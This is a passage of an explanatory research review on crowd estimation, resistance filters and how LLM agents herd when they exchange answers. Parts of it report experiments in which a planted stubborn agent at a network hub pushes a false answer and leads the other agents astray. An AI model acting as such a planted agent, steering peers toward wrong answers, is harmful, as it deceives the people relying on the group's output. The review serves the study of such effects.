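| Type | Social weight | Initial answers | Revised answers |
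|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict | below 0 | intermediate | less accurate than before |
| Keep | 0 | most accurate | unchanged |
| Compromise | between 0 and 1 | intermediate | better than keeping with 43% experts or more |
| Adopt | 1 | among the least accurate | among the most accurate with 43% experts or more |
| Overreact | above 1 | among the least accurate | among the most accurate with 43% experts or more |

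Even without experts, people who adopted the group's value ended up about as accurate as the other types, and with 80 per cent experts they were almost perfect. These followers' initial answers were poor, which is a reason to leave them out, as the filter does. But when their peers are well informed, the filter also discards the good answers that followers give afterwards.

Jayles and colleagues built a simulation in which nobody knows more than anyone else and people tend to keep estimates that are already close to the group's. It reproduced the accuracy of most types of people fairly well, including those who kept their estimates. It failed for those who fully adopted the group's answer, whose real initial estimates were worse than the simulated ones. So the accuracy of people who kept their estimates may come largely from being close to the group, while the inaccuracy of adopters is better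 evidence of a difference in knowledge. This supports leaving out full adopters more than it supports trusting everyone who keeps their estimate.

The 2021 experiment comes closer to the evidence required to support the filter. Jayles and colleagues split the answers at the median social weight and found that the low-weight half had been more accurate before participants saw any peer estimates. That half's median was also closer to the truth than the other half's, though by a smaller margin. This is encouraging because the questions were new. But the comparison was with the high-weight half, not the whole crowd, and people again mostly guessed too low. Their greater tendency to follow higher values could explain at least part of the difference.

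### The nearest thing to a fresh test

Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, compared resisters with other people directly and found no difference. They asked 602 people to estimate the number of objects in a jar holding 659. They then told each person the average of some earlier guesses, but a computer had really picked that number at random between half and double the person's own estimate. People could revise their guess, and only the second guess counted towards a prize.

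After seeing the number, 231 people kept their initial estimate and 371 changed it. The two groups' initial estimates had almost the same distribution (p = 0.938), and neither group was significantly more accurate, however the estimates were averaged. Given the spread of guesses that Kao and colleagues report, the sample was large enough to usually detect a difference of about 20 per cent between the two groups' geometric means. By comparison, the filter more than doubled the crowd's estimate on two questions in Zurich.

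The random numbers may explain why the usual link between accuracy and resistance disappeared. They made a person's distance from the supposed group unrelated to their accuracy, so accurate people no longer had the advantage of starting closer to it. If that closeness normally produces much of the link, the link should disappear under these conditions.

But the jar may also have been a poor test of whether the filter can find hidden knowledge, because everyone could see the jar and few people could have known anything special about it. The line that Kao and colleagues fitted to their data puts the median guess for this jar only about 15 per cent too low. The filter also found no distinct subgroup in Zurich on the questions where the crowd's error was that small. The null result counts against treating resistance as a general sign of expertise, but it doesn't refute the filter on questions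 with a large shared bias.

Kao and colleagues proposed correcting the bias itself instead of selecting people. They used five jars holding between 54 and 27,852 objects, and 812 people in all, to measure how far guesses typically fall short. Their corrected median reverses that pattern:

corrected estimate = exp[(ln M − 0.68) / 0.87]

where M is the crowd's median guess. A median of 1,000, for example, becomes about 1,285. This is a disciplined version of the doubling rule, because the size of the correction comes from other jars with known contents. In simulations, the corrected median and two related measures each beat five standard averages in 58 to 78 per cent of comparisons. The advantage was smaller in samples of real guesses, where the new measures needed about 200 earlier estimates to overtake the standard ones. The correction requires no second estimate from anyone. However, it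 does require similar questions with known answers, which the filter can do without.

### Why results may not carry over to other questions

The effect of giving some people more say also depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. Almaatouq and colleagues examined 687 group estimates on 54 tasks and checked whether a bell curve or a skewed, log-normal curve fitted the initial estimates better. Equal influence gave the more accurate group average when the bell curve fitted better, and unequal influence did when the skewed curve fitted better.

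Their explanation doesn't require the influential people to know anything special. A few absurdly high guesses can pull up the arithmetic mean, and giving extra weight to one person chosen at random usually reduces that pull, because most people didn't make such a guess. A gain from listening mainly to a minority is therefore weak evidence that the minority is well informed. This objection largely doesn't apply to the Zurich results, because Madirolas and de Polavieja used geometric means on both sides of the comparison. It would apply to a future test that compared resisters with the crowd's arithmetic mean.

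Several experiments with people, but not all, have found a modest link between accuracy and resistance to influence. The filter built on that link has improved estimates on four questions, all from the dataset on which its inventors developed it. There is no known replication of the full filter on new questions, but the data for one already exist, since Becker and colleagues published their participants' initial and revised answers. For the percentage questions, they asked some groups for one share and others for its complement, such as the percentage of people wearing hats and the percentage not wearing them. A crowd that guesses too low on the first should guess too high on the second, so a filter that works would have to raise one estimate and lower the other.

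## When can leaving out the followers improve a group's answer?

Leaving out the followers helps when the resisters' initial estimates are centred closer to the truth than the whole group's, by enough to make up for averaging fewer people. For numerical estimates, both parts of this condition can be stated exactly. One reason votes work differently is that an agent may keep its answer simply because most of its peers share it.

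### How far a filter can move the answer

Let y be the logarithm of a member's initial estimate, and let K be 1 for members the filter keeps and 0 for those it drops. Then

mean of y among the kept − mean of y among all = Cov(K, y) / mean(K)

The covariance, Cov(K, y), is the average of K × y minus the product of the averages of K and y. It is positive if the kept members tend to have higher estimates than the others and zero if keeping has nothing to do with the estimates. Mean(K) is the share of members the filter keeps. The formula holds because the kept members' mean equals the average of K × y divided by the average of K.

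Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used this identity to study surveys in which people decide for themselves whether to respond. A pollster wants the covariance to be zero, so that the respondents resemble everyone else. For the resistance filter to help, the covariance must be nonzero and have the sign that moves the group's mean toward the truth. If the mean is too low by B, raising it by less than 2B brings it closer to the truth, and raising it by exactly B removes the bias.

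Meng also splits the shift into three factors:

shift = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between K and y, f is the share of members kept, and σ is the standard deviation of all the y values. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a filter that keeps a quarter of the group can move the mean by at most 1.73 standard deviations. On the Zurich border question, the filter raised the estimate from 302 to 714 km, a shift of 0.86 in natural logarithms. If it kept a quarter of the students and their estimates had the typical standard deviation of 1.39, the correlation was about 0.36.

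Choosing members at random also produces correlations, typically of about 1/√N in either direction for a group of N. For 96 students that is about 0.1, so 0.36 is much larger than chance would typically produce. For 12 AI agents it is about 0.3, so a shift as large as the one in Zurich could easily occur by chance on any single question.

### Three groups of twelve

Suppose the truth is 0 on the log scale, the filter keeps three of the 12 members, and, for now, nobody makes random errors. A bias of −1 means guessing 63 per cent too low.

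| Biases in the group | Who resists | Mean of all 12 | Mean of the three kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine members −1, three members 0 | The three unbiased members | −0.75 | 0 |
| Nine members −1, three members 0 | Any three, regardless of bias | −0.75 | −0.75 on average |
| All members −1 | Any three | −1 | −1 |

If the members who resist are exactly the unbiased ones, the filter removes the whole error. A less precise filter can still reduce the bias. A quarter of the full group is unbiased, so any selection that is more than a quarter unbiased has a mean closer to 0.

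When resistance is unrelated to bias, the expected answer stays at −0.75, but the actual answer becomes less predictable. Of the 220 ways to choose three members out of 12, 84 contain only biased members, and the mean drops to −1. In 108, one of the three is unbiased and the mean is −0.67. In 27 it is −0.33, and in one it is 0. So a useless filter improves the answer 62 per cent of the time, usually by a little, and makes it worse 38 per cent of the time by a larger amount. The expected squared error rises from 0.563 to 0.614. A test that only counted the questions on which the filter helped would make random selection look good.

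*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (Kim and Wang, 2018) gives a general formula for this added variance, (1 − f)σ²/m, where m is the number of members kept. The formula assumes that each member has the same independent chance of being kept, and it gives 0.047 here. If exactly three members are kept, the added variance is 0.051.

If every agent has the same bias, there is no better subgroup to find. Copies of one model have the same average answer over many runs, but they can still differ on a particular run, so a group of copies may contain a better subgroup on that run. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five AI agents built on one model and found that the agents differed little in average performance. But randomness gave them different initial beliefs on individual questions, and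 deliberation made use of those differences. Leaving out the followers could help such a group if the copy that happens to reason correctly also tends to keep its answer.

### What the smaller group costs

Real estimates also contain random errors, and fewer members cancel fewer of them. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of r, the mean of k members has a variance of

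(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With independent errors (r = 0), cutting the group from 12 members to three raises the variance from 0.083 to 0.333. With correlated errors (r = 0.6), the variance rises less, from 0.633 to 0.733, because the dropped members were mostly repeating errors that the others also made. Errors that all members share contribute 0.6 to the correlated group's variance, however many members the filter keeps.

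The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. In the group with three unbiased members and independent errors, a perfect filter reduces it from 0.646 to 0.333. If the filter instead keeps one unbiased member and two biased ones, the unbiased share still rises from one in four to one in three, but the squared error increases from 0.646 to 0.778 because the reduction in squared bias is smaller than the increase in variance. With r = 0.6, the same selection reduces the squared error from 1.196 to 1.178. Selecting members by resistance when it is only weakly linked to accuracy may therefore help a group whose errors are strongly correlated, but not one whose errors are independent.

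Bause and colleagues prove a similar condition for AI agents that assign probabilities to possible answers. Giving competent agents more weight beats a fixed weighting only if it reduces the average individual error by more than it reduces diversity. This is the diversity prediction theorem with unequal weights. In the example without random errors, keeping the three unbiased members lowers the average individual squared error by 0.75 and diversity by 0.19. Keeping three members at random leaves the average individual error unchanged in expectation but still reduces diversity.

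### When resistance is a sign of knowledge

A member who cares only about accuracy should weigh its own estimate against the group's value by how reliable each is. Suppose neither is biased, their errors are independent, and the variances of these errors are v for the member and g for the group's value. The most accurate compromise has a social weight of

w = v / (v + g)

If the two variances are equal, the member moves halfway. If its own variance is a third of the group's, it moves a quarter of the way. The rule weights each estimate in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If all members follow this rule and see group values with the same variance, ranking them by resistance also ranks them by precision.

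*Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) extends this idea to groups that revise repeatedly. Each member chooses how much weight to keep on its own opinion, aiming only to make its own final estimate as precise as possible. In every strict equilibrium, where any member who changed this choice alone would do worse, the initial estimates end up with weights proportional to their precision, which is also the best outcome for the group. Refusing to move at all is never a member's best choice if all the others are willing to move. The model therefore predicts that well-informed members will put small positive weights on others' opinions, whereas the Zurich data peak at exactly 0.

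Under the rule, members should also move much further than people usually do. If 12 members are equally well informed and their errors are independent, each should move eleven-twelfths of the way to the average of the other 11. A member should move less than halfway only if they are more than 11 times as precise as a typical peer. About half of the Zurich students resisted influence, and it's unlikely that so many were that much more precise than their peers.

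A member's resistance to its peers can only show how precise it believes its information to be. A badly informed member that overestimates the precision of its information will resist as much as an expert. Bause and colleagues found that confident AI agents stuck to their initial beliefs more, but that this confidence wasn't necessarily grounded in competence. In the experiments in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a stubborn agent promoting a false answer drew the others towards that answer.

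A precise member can also be biased, though Como and colleagues assume that no member is. Someone who always uses the same wrong method may give very consistent answers and see no reason to doubt them. Leaving out the followers can correct a shared bias only if they know that their method is crude, as Madirolas and de Polavieja suppose of the students who pictured the border as a straight line.

### A model in which members stay anchored

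The Friedkin–Johnsen model describes what happens when such members keep revising. At each round,

next estimate = a × (weighted average of current estimates) + (1 − a) × initial estimate

The susceptibility, a, is 0 for a member who never moves and 1 for a member with no attachment to its initial estimate. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of such models, distinguishes a member's innate opinion, which stays fixed and private, from its expressed opinion, which changes. In the first round, susceptibility equals social weight, and Madirolas and de Polavieja's revision rule is one round of this model on the log scale. In later rounds, the initial estimate still pulls the member back.

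If everyone sees the plain mean of the whole group, the group's mean eventually settles at

Σ (1 − aᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (1 − aᵢ)

where yᵢ is member i's initial estimate. Each initial estimate gets a weight proportional to its owner's stubbornness, so deliberation already works as a soft resistance filter that leaves nobody out. Suppose the three unbiased members have a susceptibility of 0.2 and the nine biased ones 0.9. The group's mean moves from −0.75 to −0.62 after one round and eventually to −0.27.

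The strict filter would take the mean to 0, but the soft version averages more people. With independent random errors of variance 1, as before, the expected squared error is 0.26 for the soft version, 0.33 for the strict filter and 0.65 for the plain mean of all initial estimates. The advantage appears only after many rounds, and only if the right members are stubborn. If the susceptibilities were reversed, deliberation would take the mean to −0.96.

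Bause and colleagues report that the model fits AI agents well. Over five rounds of multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error between its predicted probabilities and the agents' was about 0.002. But the agents consistently ended in agreement, which happens in the model only under special conditions, such as when members have little attachment to their initial views.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found even weaker anchoring. They simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04. The agents instead drifted towards a view that depended on the model and the topic, and adding this drift to the equation cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Probine and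 colleagues assigned the initial opinions through prompts, and an agent might hold more firmly to an answer it had worked out itself. They also caution that the drift may partly reflect the prompts or how they measured opinions.

If the drift also occurs with factual estimates, the filter could make the group's answer worse. Suppose the correct answer is 0 but the model tends towards −1. Nine agents start at −1 and stay there, so their social weight is 0. Three start at 0 and drift 30 per cent of the way to −1 on their second attempt, without any influence from their peers. Because the group mean is −0.75, the formula gives these three a social weight of 0.4. A filter with a threshold of 0.25 would drop them and move the group's answer from −0.75 to −1. A no-peer control, which asks the same agents again without showing them any peer answers, would reveal the drift.

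### Who should be stubborn, and by how much

A designer can also use the Friedkin–Johnsen model to choose susceptibilities that make the group's answer more accurate. In *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows every member's bias and can set every member's susceptibility. They look for the settings that bring the group's final mean as close as possible to the truth, ignoring random error. The settings affect this mean only through the final weight of each initial estimate, which the paper calls social power.

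If all members err in the same direction, the least biased member should get all the social power, and everyone else should have a susceptibility of 1. In a network where every member can influence every other, directly or through others, the least biased member needs only some attachment to its initial estimate, because nobody else has any. But if the followers can't be fully susceptible, a least biased member who listens directly to more biased ones should not move from its initial estimate at all.

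This supports excluding the more biased members, but it ignores random error. Suppose 12 members have biases of −0.4, −0.5 and so on down to −1.5, with independent random errors of variance 1. Keeping only the least biased member gives an expected squared error of 1.16, compared with 0.99 for keeping everyone. The error is lowest, at 0.55, when the four least biased members are kept. Tian and colleagues do consider variance, but in their preferred formulation they reduce it only as far as possible without increasing the bias.

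If some members guess too high and others too low, the best weights make their biases cancel. Tian and colleagues prove that this is always possible with every member contributing. In one of their examples, five members have the following biases and listen to each other to different degrees:

| Bias | Susceptibility | Share of social power |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 27% |
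| −6 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 13% |

These settings are one of many solutions that reduce the collective bias to zero. The most accurate member, with a bias of 1, is also the most susceptible. Excluding members entirely can do badly here. The plain mean of all five biases is 0.2, while keeping only the two most stubborn members gives 0.5 and keeping only the most accurate gives 1. But dropping the most accurate member and averaging the other four would give exactly 0.

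If all members have the same bias, no choice of susceptibilities changes the collective bias, just as no filter does.

Tian and colleagues suggest measuring biases on earlier tasks with known answers. When all members err in the same direction, the developer needs to know only that direction and each member's average estimate. If everyone guesses too low, for instance, the least biased member is the one who guesses highest on average. When the directions differ, the developer needs only the relative sizes of the biases, as long as these stay in proportion from task to task. But a developer with such records can apply the best weights directly to the agents' initial answers and skip the deliberation, so the resistance filter is for groups without them.

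## Do AI agents herd when they exchange answers, and does it make them less accurate?

AI agents readily converge when they see each other's answers, but whether this amounts to herding depends largely on which models are in the group. In most experiments so far, copies of one model came to agree without becoming much more accurate, while groups of different models usually became slightly more accurate. Accuracy falls most in designs where one badly placed agent influences all the others.

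### Different models gain from talking

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas put three small models in a simulated chat room: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google). For the disk-counting task, the researchers took 14 photographs of a jar holding between 38 and 589 disks, with a one-euro coin beside it for scale. Each model estimated the number of disks in each photograph 12 times, which gave 12 groups of three per photograph. The researchers prompted the agents to seek consensus, and all but one of the 168 groups reached it.

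The average squared error, on a base-10 log scale, fell from 0.195 for the mean of a group's three initial estimates to 0.164 for the number the group agreed on. This means a typical group went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.8 to a factor of about 2.5. The agents' private answers also improved, from an average error of 0.230 before the discussion to 0.159 after it.

Averaging alone could not have lowered the error to 0.164, since it only reduced it from 0.230 to 0.195. By the diversity prediction theorem, that reduction means the three estimates had a diversity of about 0.035 (assuming the averages are also logarithmic), so most of the error was common to the group. The groups must therefore have settled on estimates better than their own average.

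When agents saw only their peers' numbers, without conversation, their revised estimates were slightly more accurate than their initial ones. Estimates after discussion were slightly more accurate still. The students in Zurich, by contrast, had shown no significant collective gain from seeing their peers' numbers. The agents' small gain from numbers may come partly from seeing the photograph again before revising, since no group saw it again without peer estimates.

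Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, the agents rated 100 machine-learning papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The conference had accepted half of them for oral presentation and rejected the others. In the other task, the agents answered 44 questions forecasting the group winners and knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues scored both tasks with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In both, the agreed answers scored better than the average of the same agents' initial answers. The agents then mostly kept to the agreed answers. For 82 of the 100 papers, their private revised ratings matched the consensus exactly.

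The football forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from prices on the betting market Polymarket, although the models' training data ended before the tournament draw. But some of the gain over the initial forecasts could come from greater confidence alone. The market's favourite won 35 of the 44 events (80 per cent). If the agents had started by giving every favourite a 70 per cent chance and raised that to 80 per cent through discussion, their expected Brier score would have improved from 0.17 to 0.16, even if they learned nothing about any particular match. This explanation doesn't apply to the disks, where there is no probability to raise.

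One model on its own often beat the mixed group. Gemini's separate answers were more accurate than the group's on disks and football, and Claude's were more accurate on papers, where Gemini did worse than the group. A developer who knows which model is best at a task should probably use that model alone. Discussion among different models is more useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

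### Copies of one model gain nothing

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the disk task with 56 clone groups of each model, and the paper task with clone groups on 20 of the papers. No model's clone groups improved significantly on the average of their initial answers. In the disk task, the data were about four to six times as likely if discussion made no difference as if it did. The clones saw the photographs as often as the mixed groups and talked under the same rules, so extra looks and computation probably don't explain the mixed groups' gain.

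Larger models show the same pattern. Schneider and Schramm asked mixed and clone groups built from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to forecast 202 events. The three agents in a group received either the same background information or different information. The score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Log loss before exchange | Log loss after exchange | p-value |
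|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | different for each agent | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Mixed | same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Clones | different for each agent | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Clones | same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for making four comparisons. The agreement with the disk and paper results is more convincing than this experiment alone.

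Before they exchanged forecasts, the mixed groups already had a log loss 0.024 lower than the clones', with the same information. Reading each other's forecasts lowered it by another 0.020, so choosing different models helped at least as much as the exchange did.

### More agreement on wrong answers

Even if an exchange leaves accuracy about the same, it can change what agreement means. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured this in groups of three copies of small open-weight models. Its 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety, and 1,700 of them have a reference answer. The agents answered alone and then revised three times, each time after reading the others' full responses. In a control called reflection, they revised the same number of times without seeing the others' responses.

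| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority, debate compared with the initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective number of independent voters after reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective number of independent voters after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

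The first two rows cover only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer in the first and last rounds. Without this restriction, debate appears to gain about three points over the vote, because unreadable answers count as wrong and are most common in the first round. Other comparisons of debate with voting may contain the same error.

Unanimous errors can become more common without accuracy falling, because the group's answer is decided by majority vote. If two of three agents are wrong, the group's answer is already wrong, and the third agent joining them removes the dissent without changing that answer. When the initial majority was wrong, debating groups of Qwen and Llama ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama without communication.

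Batra and colleagues ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. At the end, about 16 per cent of the reflecting Qwen groups still disagreed, compared with less than 1 per cent of the debating ones. As with the students in Zurich, the spread of the debating groups' answers was no longer a useful sign that an answer needed checking.

Llama's average change in accuracy was near zero because a loss on knowledge questions offset a gain on safety questions. Between the initial vote and the end of debate, the majority's accuracy fell from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent on knowledge questions and rose from 73.9 to 78.1 per cent on safety questions. Unanimous errors on knowledge questions were about twice as common after debate (22.9 per cent) as after reflection (11.0 per cent).

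The effective number of independent voters in the table is

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right. It is 3 if they make errors independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Even after reflection, three copies were worth fewer than two independent voters, partly because copies find the same questions hard. On questions that had initially divided the group, the number was between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection and between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate.

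Any group that always agrees gets a value near 1, even if its members agree because they have corrected each other's mistakes, so such a value alone is not a sign of harm. The low values here show that the copies converged, but they gained little accuracy from doing so.

Many agents also settled on a new answer before working anything out themselves. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they read a round's messages and forced them to answer. Among agents that went on to change their answers, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65 per cent of cases for Qwen, 52 for Llama and 49 for Gemma. In reflection, the figures were 22, 35 and 13 per cent. The reasoning such an agent writes afterwards is therefore a poor guide to why it changed its answer. This doesn't prove blind copying, because the agent had already read its peers' arguments and a good one could have persuaded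 it.

### Why debate may leave average accuracy unchanged

A simple model of debate predicts roughly this combination of flat accuracy and growing agreement. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models an agent's belief as a tally for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds one to the matching tally for every response it has seen, including its own.

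Suppose three copies each start with three tallies for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each then has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer and gives it with 60 per cent probability. After seeing all three answers, each has eight tallies.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
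| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.6, because some groups' shifts towards the truth cancel other groups' shifts away from it. Choi and colleagues prove that the shifts cancel in every round if an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies that all read each other meet this condition. A sequence whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale.

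The exchange moves all three agents in the same direction. In the example, one exchange raises the chance that all three are wrong from 6.4 to 7.8 per cent, and the chance that all three are right from 21.6 to 23.6 per cent. The chance that a majority vote is right falls from 64.8 to 64.2 per cent, because voting works by cancelling independent errors and the exchange makes the agents' errors less independent.

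Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of one model. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. In the last column, a central agent combines the others' responses in each round.

| Model | Single agent | Vote on initial answers | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Central agent, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
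| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 60.9 |

These losses are larger than any in the averages that Batra and colleagues report, but Qwen's loss after two rounds of debate comes entirely from one benchmark, a set of 100 arithmetic problems. A vote among Qwen agents was right on 99 per cent of these problems, compared with 81 per cent for a single agent. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems tend to differ from one another, so even a few agents with the right answer can win a vote. After five rounds of debate, the group's accuracy on these problems was 67 per cent. On the other six benchmarks, two rounds of debate and voting were almost equally accurate, at 73.4 and 73.2 per cent respectively.

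Neutral drift can't easily explain a fall below the accuracy of a single agent, but a limit on response length may explain part of it. Choi and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Batra and colleagues found that this limit cut off 28 to 50 per cent of responses from a newer Qwen model before the final answer. If the same happened in Choi and colleagues' experiments, some of the losses came from unfinished responses rather than herding.

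The tally model also leaves out the content of what agents say to each other, so a sound argument and a muddled one each add one tally. If right answers persuade more often than wrong ones, the average belief in the right answer will rise. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme case by locking each agent's answer as soon as it was right, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds was then 82.9 per cent, well above the vote's accuracy.

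In mixed groups, individual beliefs can change on average because weak agents read stronger agents' answers, but Choi and colleagues prove that a collective version of the belief does not. The gains of real mixed groups on the disk task must therefore come from something their model leaves out, most likely that better estimates came with more convincing reasons.

### When one agent has everyone's attention

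An agent may also have more influence than its peers because of its position in the group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, study agents that take in only some of the messages available to them. Each source has a score, which is higher if the reader hears from it often and if it is central in the network. The reader's weight on source j is

weightⱼ = scoreⱼ^(1/β) / Σ scoreₖ^(1/β)

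where β is the width of attention. Take three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a β of 1, the weights equal the scores. At 0.1, the first source gets 99 per cent of the weight, and at 10, the three get 35, 33 and 32 per cent.

Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified group in which agents average numbers with independent errors. They prove that if attention is narrow enough and one agent, the hub, is everyone else's top source, the group's final estimate has an effective sample size of at most 8, no matter how many agents there are. As attention narrows further (β approaches 0), the effective sample size approaches 2, because only the initial estimates of the hub and its own top source still count. With very wide attention, every initial estimate counts equally, provided that the links run both ways and all agents hear from the same number of others.

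This effective sample size differs from the effective number of independent voters. If three agents with independent errors all adopt the exact average of their initial estimates, the effective sample size is 3, because the average weights those estimates equally. But the agents count as only one independent voter, because their revised answers are identical. A group can therefore pool its information perfectly and still leave an outsider no disagreement to treat as a warning sign.

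In their experiments with language models, Liu and colleagues used β to decide which peers' messages went into an agent's prompt. They also placed an agent at the hub that promoted a wrong answer and never changed it. The agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B, were given three tasks. In the first, they had to pool private clues. In the second, based on the party game Werewolf, they had to identify a player who was deceiving them. In the third, they held an ordinary debate over multiple-choice questions.

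| Task | Agents | Accuracy, narrow attention | Accuracy, wide attention | Accuracy, narrow attention, without the planted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling clues | 8 | 8% | 73% | 58% |
| Werewolf | 6 | 0% | 87% | 71% |
| Ordinary debate | 8 | 30% | 37% | 35% |

In the first two tasks, narrow attention was disastrous only when combined with the planted agent. In ordinary debate, where each agent already has its own answer to the whole question, even that combination did little damage. The experiments by Batra and colleagues had no hub, because all three agents read each other equally.

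The result matters more for designs that route everything through a coordinator. Choi and colleagues tested groups with a central agent and found that, on average, they did worse than a single agent, even though no agent had been planted to lie. Becker, Brackbill and Centola had earlier found that human networks similarly depended on the person at the center.

### Which groups herd harmfully?

Clone groups herd more than mixed groups. When clones exchange answers, they converge, their accuracy barely changes on average, and they agree on wrong answers more often than they do without communication. Giving copies different roles doesn't reliably make them act like a mixed group. When Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to act as a mathematician, a lawyer, a programmer and so on, voting got 93.7 per cent of school mathematics problems right, while two rounds of debate got only 80.3 per cent.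 On medical questions, a group with similar roles gained from debate, but by only five questions out of 272.

Ordinary debate reduces accuracy most clearly on questions with a single right answer, such as the knowledge questions given to Llama and the arithmetic problems. An agent that changes its mind on such a question gives up its old answer completely, whereas an agent estimating a quantity can move partway toward its peers, which needn't change the group's average. Clones' numerical estimates did not become significantly worse in any experiment here, but the evidence on numbers is thin and comes mostly from jars of disks.

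An older experiment suggests that exchanging only numerical estimates can make even copies of one model more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) had copies of GPT-3.5 play Democrats and Republicans with detailed life stories. The agents estimated politically charged quantities, such as unemployment, and saw the average of four peers' estimates between rounds. The error of the group's mean fell by 7.6 per cent of the true value, compared with 33 per cent in the original experiment with people. When the agents reasoned step by step before answering, as current models usually do, the error fell by only 1.1 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change.

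Full arguments influence agents more than bare answers do. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning without its final answer moved Qwen agents about twice as much as the answer without the reasoning. In mixed groups, conversation improved the disk estimates more than exchanging numbers did, but clones that exchanged full arguments gained little or nothing. Persuasive arguments can therefore spread mistakes as well as corrections through a group of copies.

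In a clone group, the developer can avoid the harm from herding by ignoring the revised answers and taking a plain vote or average of all the initial ones, so the resistance filter has to beat that result. In a mixed group, the revised answers are often better than the initial ones, so the filter would have to pick out resisters good enough to make up for discarding what the agents learned from each other.

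## How do AI agents revise their answers, and how does this differ from human conformity?

Like people, AI agents change their answers more often when more peers disagree with them and when the question is hard. But their response also depends on details of the prompt, such as the order of the peers' answers and whether it identifies who gave them. This is a problem for the resistance filter, which is based on the idea that an agent that keeps its answer may know something the others don't.

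Studies of people and studies of AI agents also measure revision differently. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports both the share of people who change their answer after advice and how far they move, measured by the weight of advice (social weight without the logarithms). Most experiments on AI agents use multiple-choice questions, where an agent either switches or doesn't, so they measure only how often agents change their answers.

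### How much weight agents give to their peers

One experiment, *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), did estimate weights. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between two options, such as acquittal and conviction. Each model received one piece of private evidence and the decisions of one to three experts, and the prompt stated how reliable each source was. In the legal scenario, the private evidence and each expert were right 55 per cent of the time.

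Evidence of this kind adds up on the log-odds scale. A signal that is right with probability q contributes ln(q/(1 − q)), with a plus or minus sign depending on which option it favours. The researchers fitted a weight to each source:

log-odds of stated confidence = a × private evidence + b × experts' decisions

A weight of 1 means the model uses the evidence exactly as probability theory requires. A weight above 1 means it treats the evidence as stronger than it is, and a weight below 1 means it treats the evidence as weaker than it is.

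| Scenario | Reliability of each signal | Weight on private evidence | Weight on experts' decisions | Experts' share of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 66% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 45% |

The last column roughly corresponds to social weight. It should be 50 per cent throughout, because an expert's decision and the private evidence were equally reliable. The models were close to that in two scenarios but followed the experts too much in the legal one, where the information was poorest.

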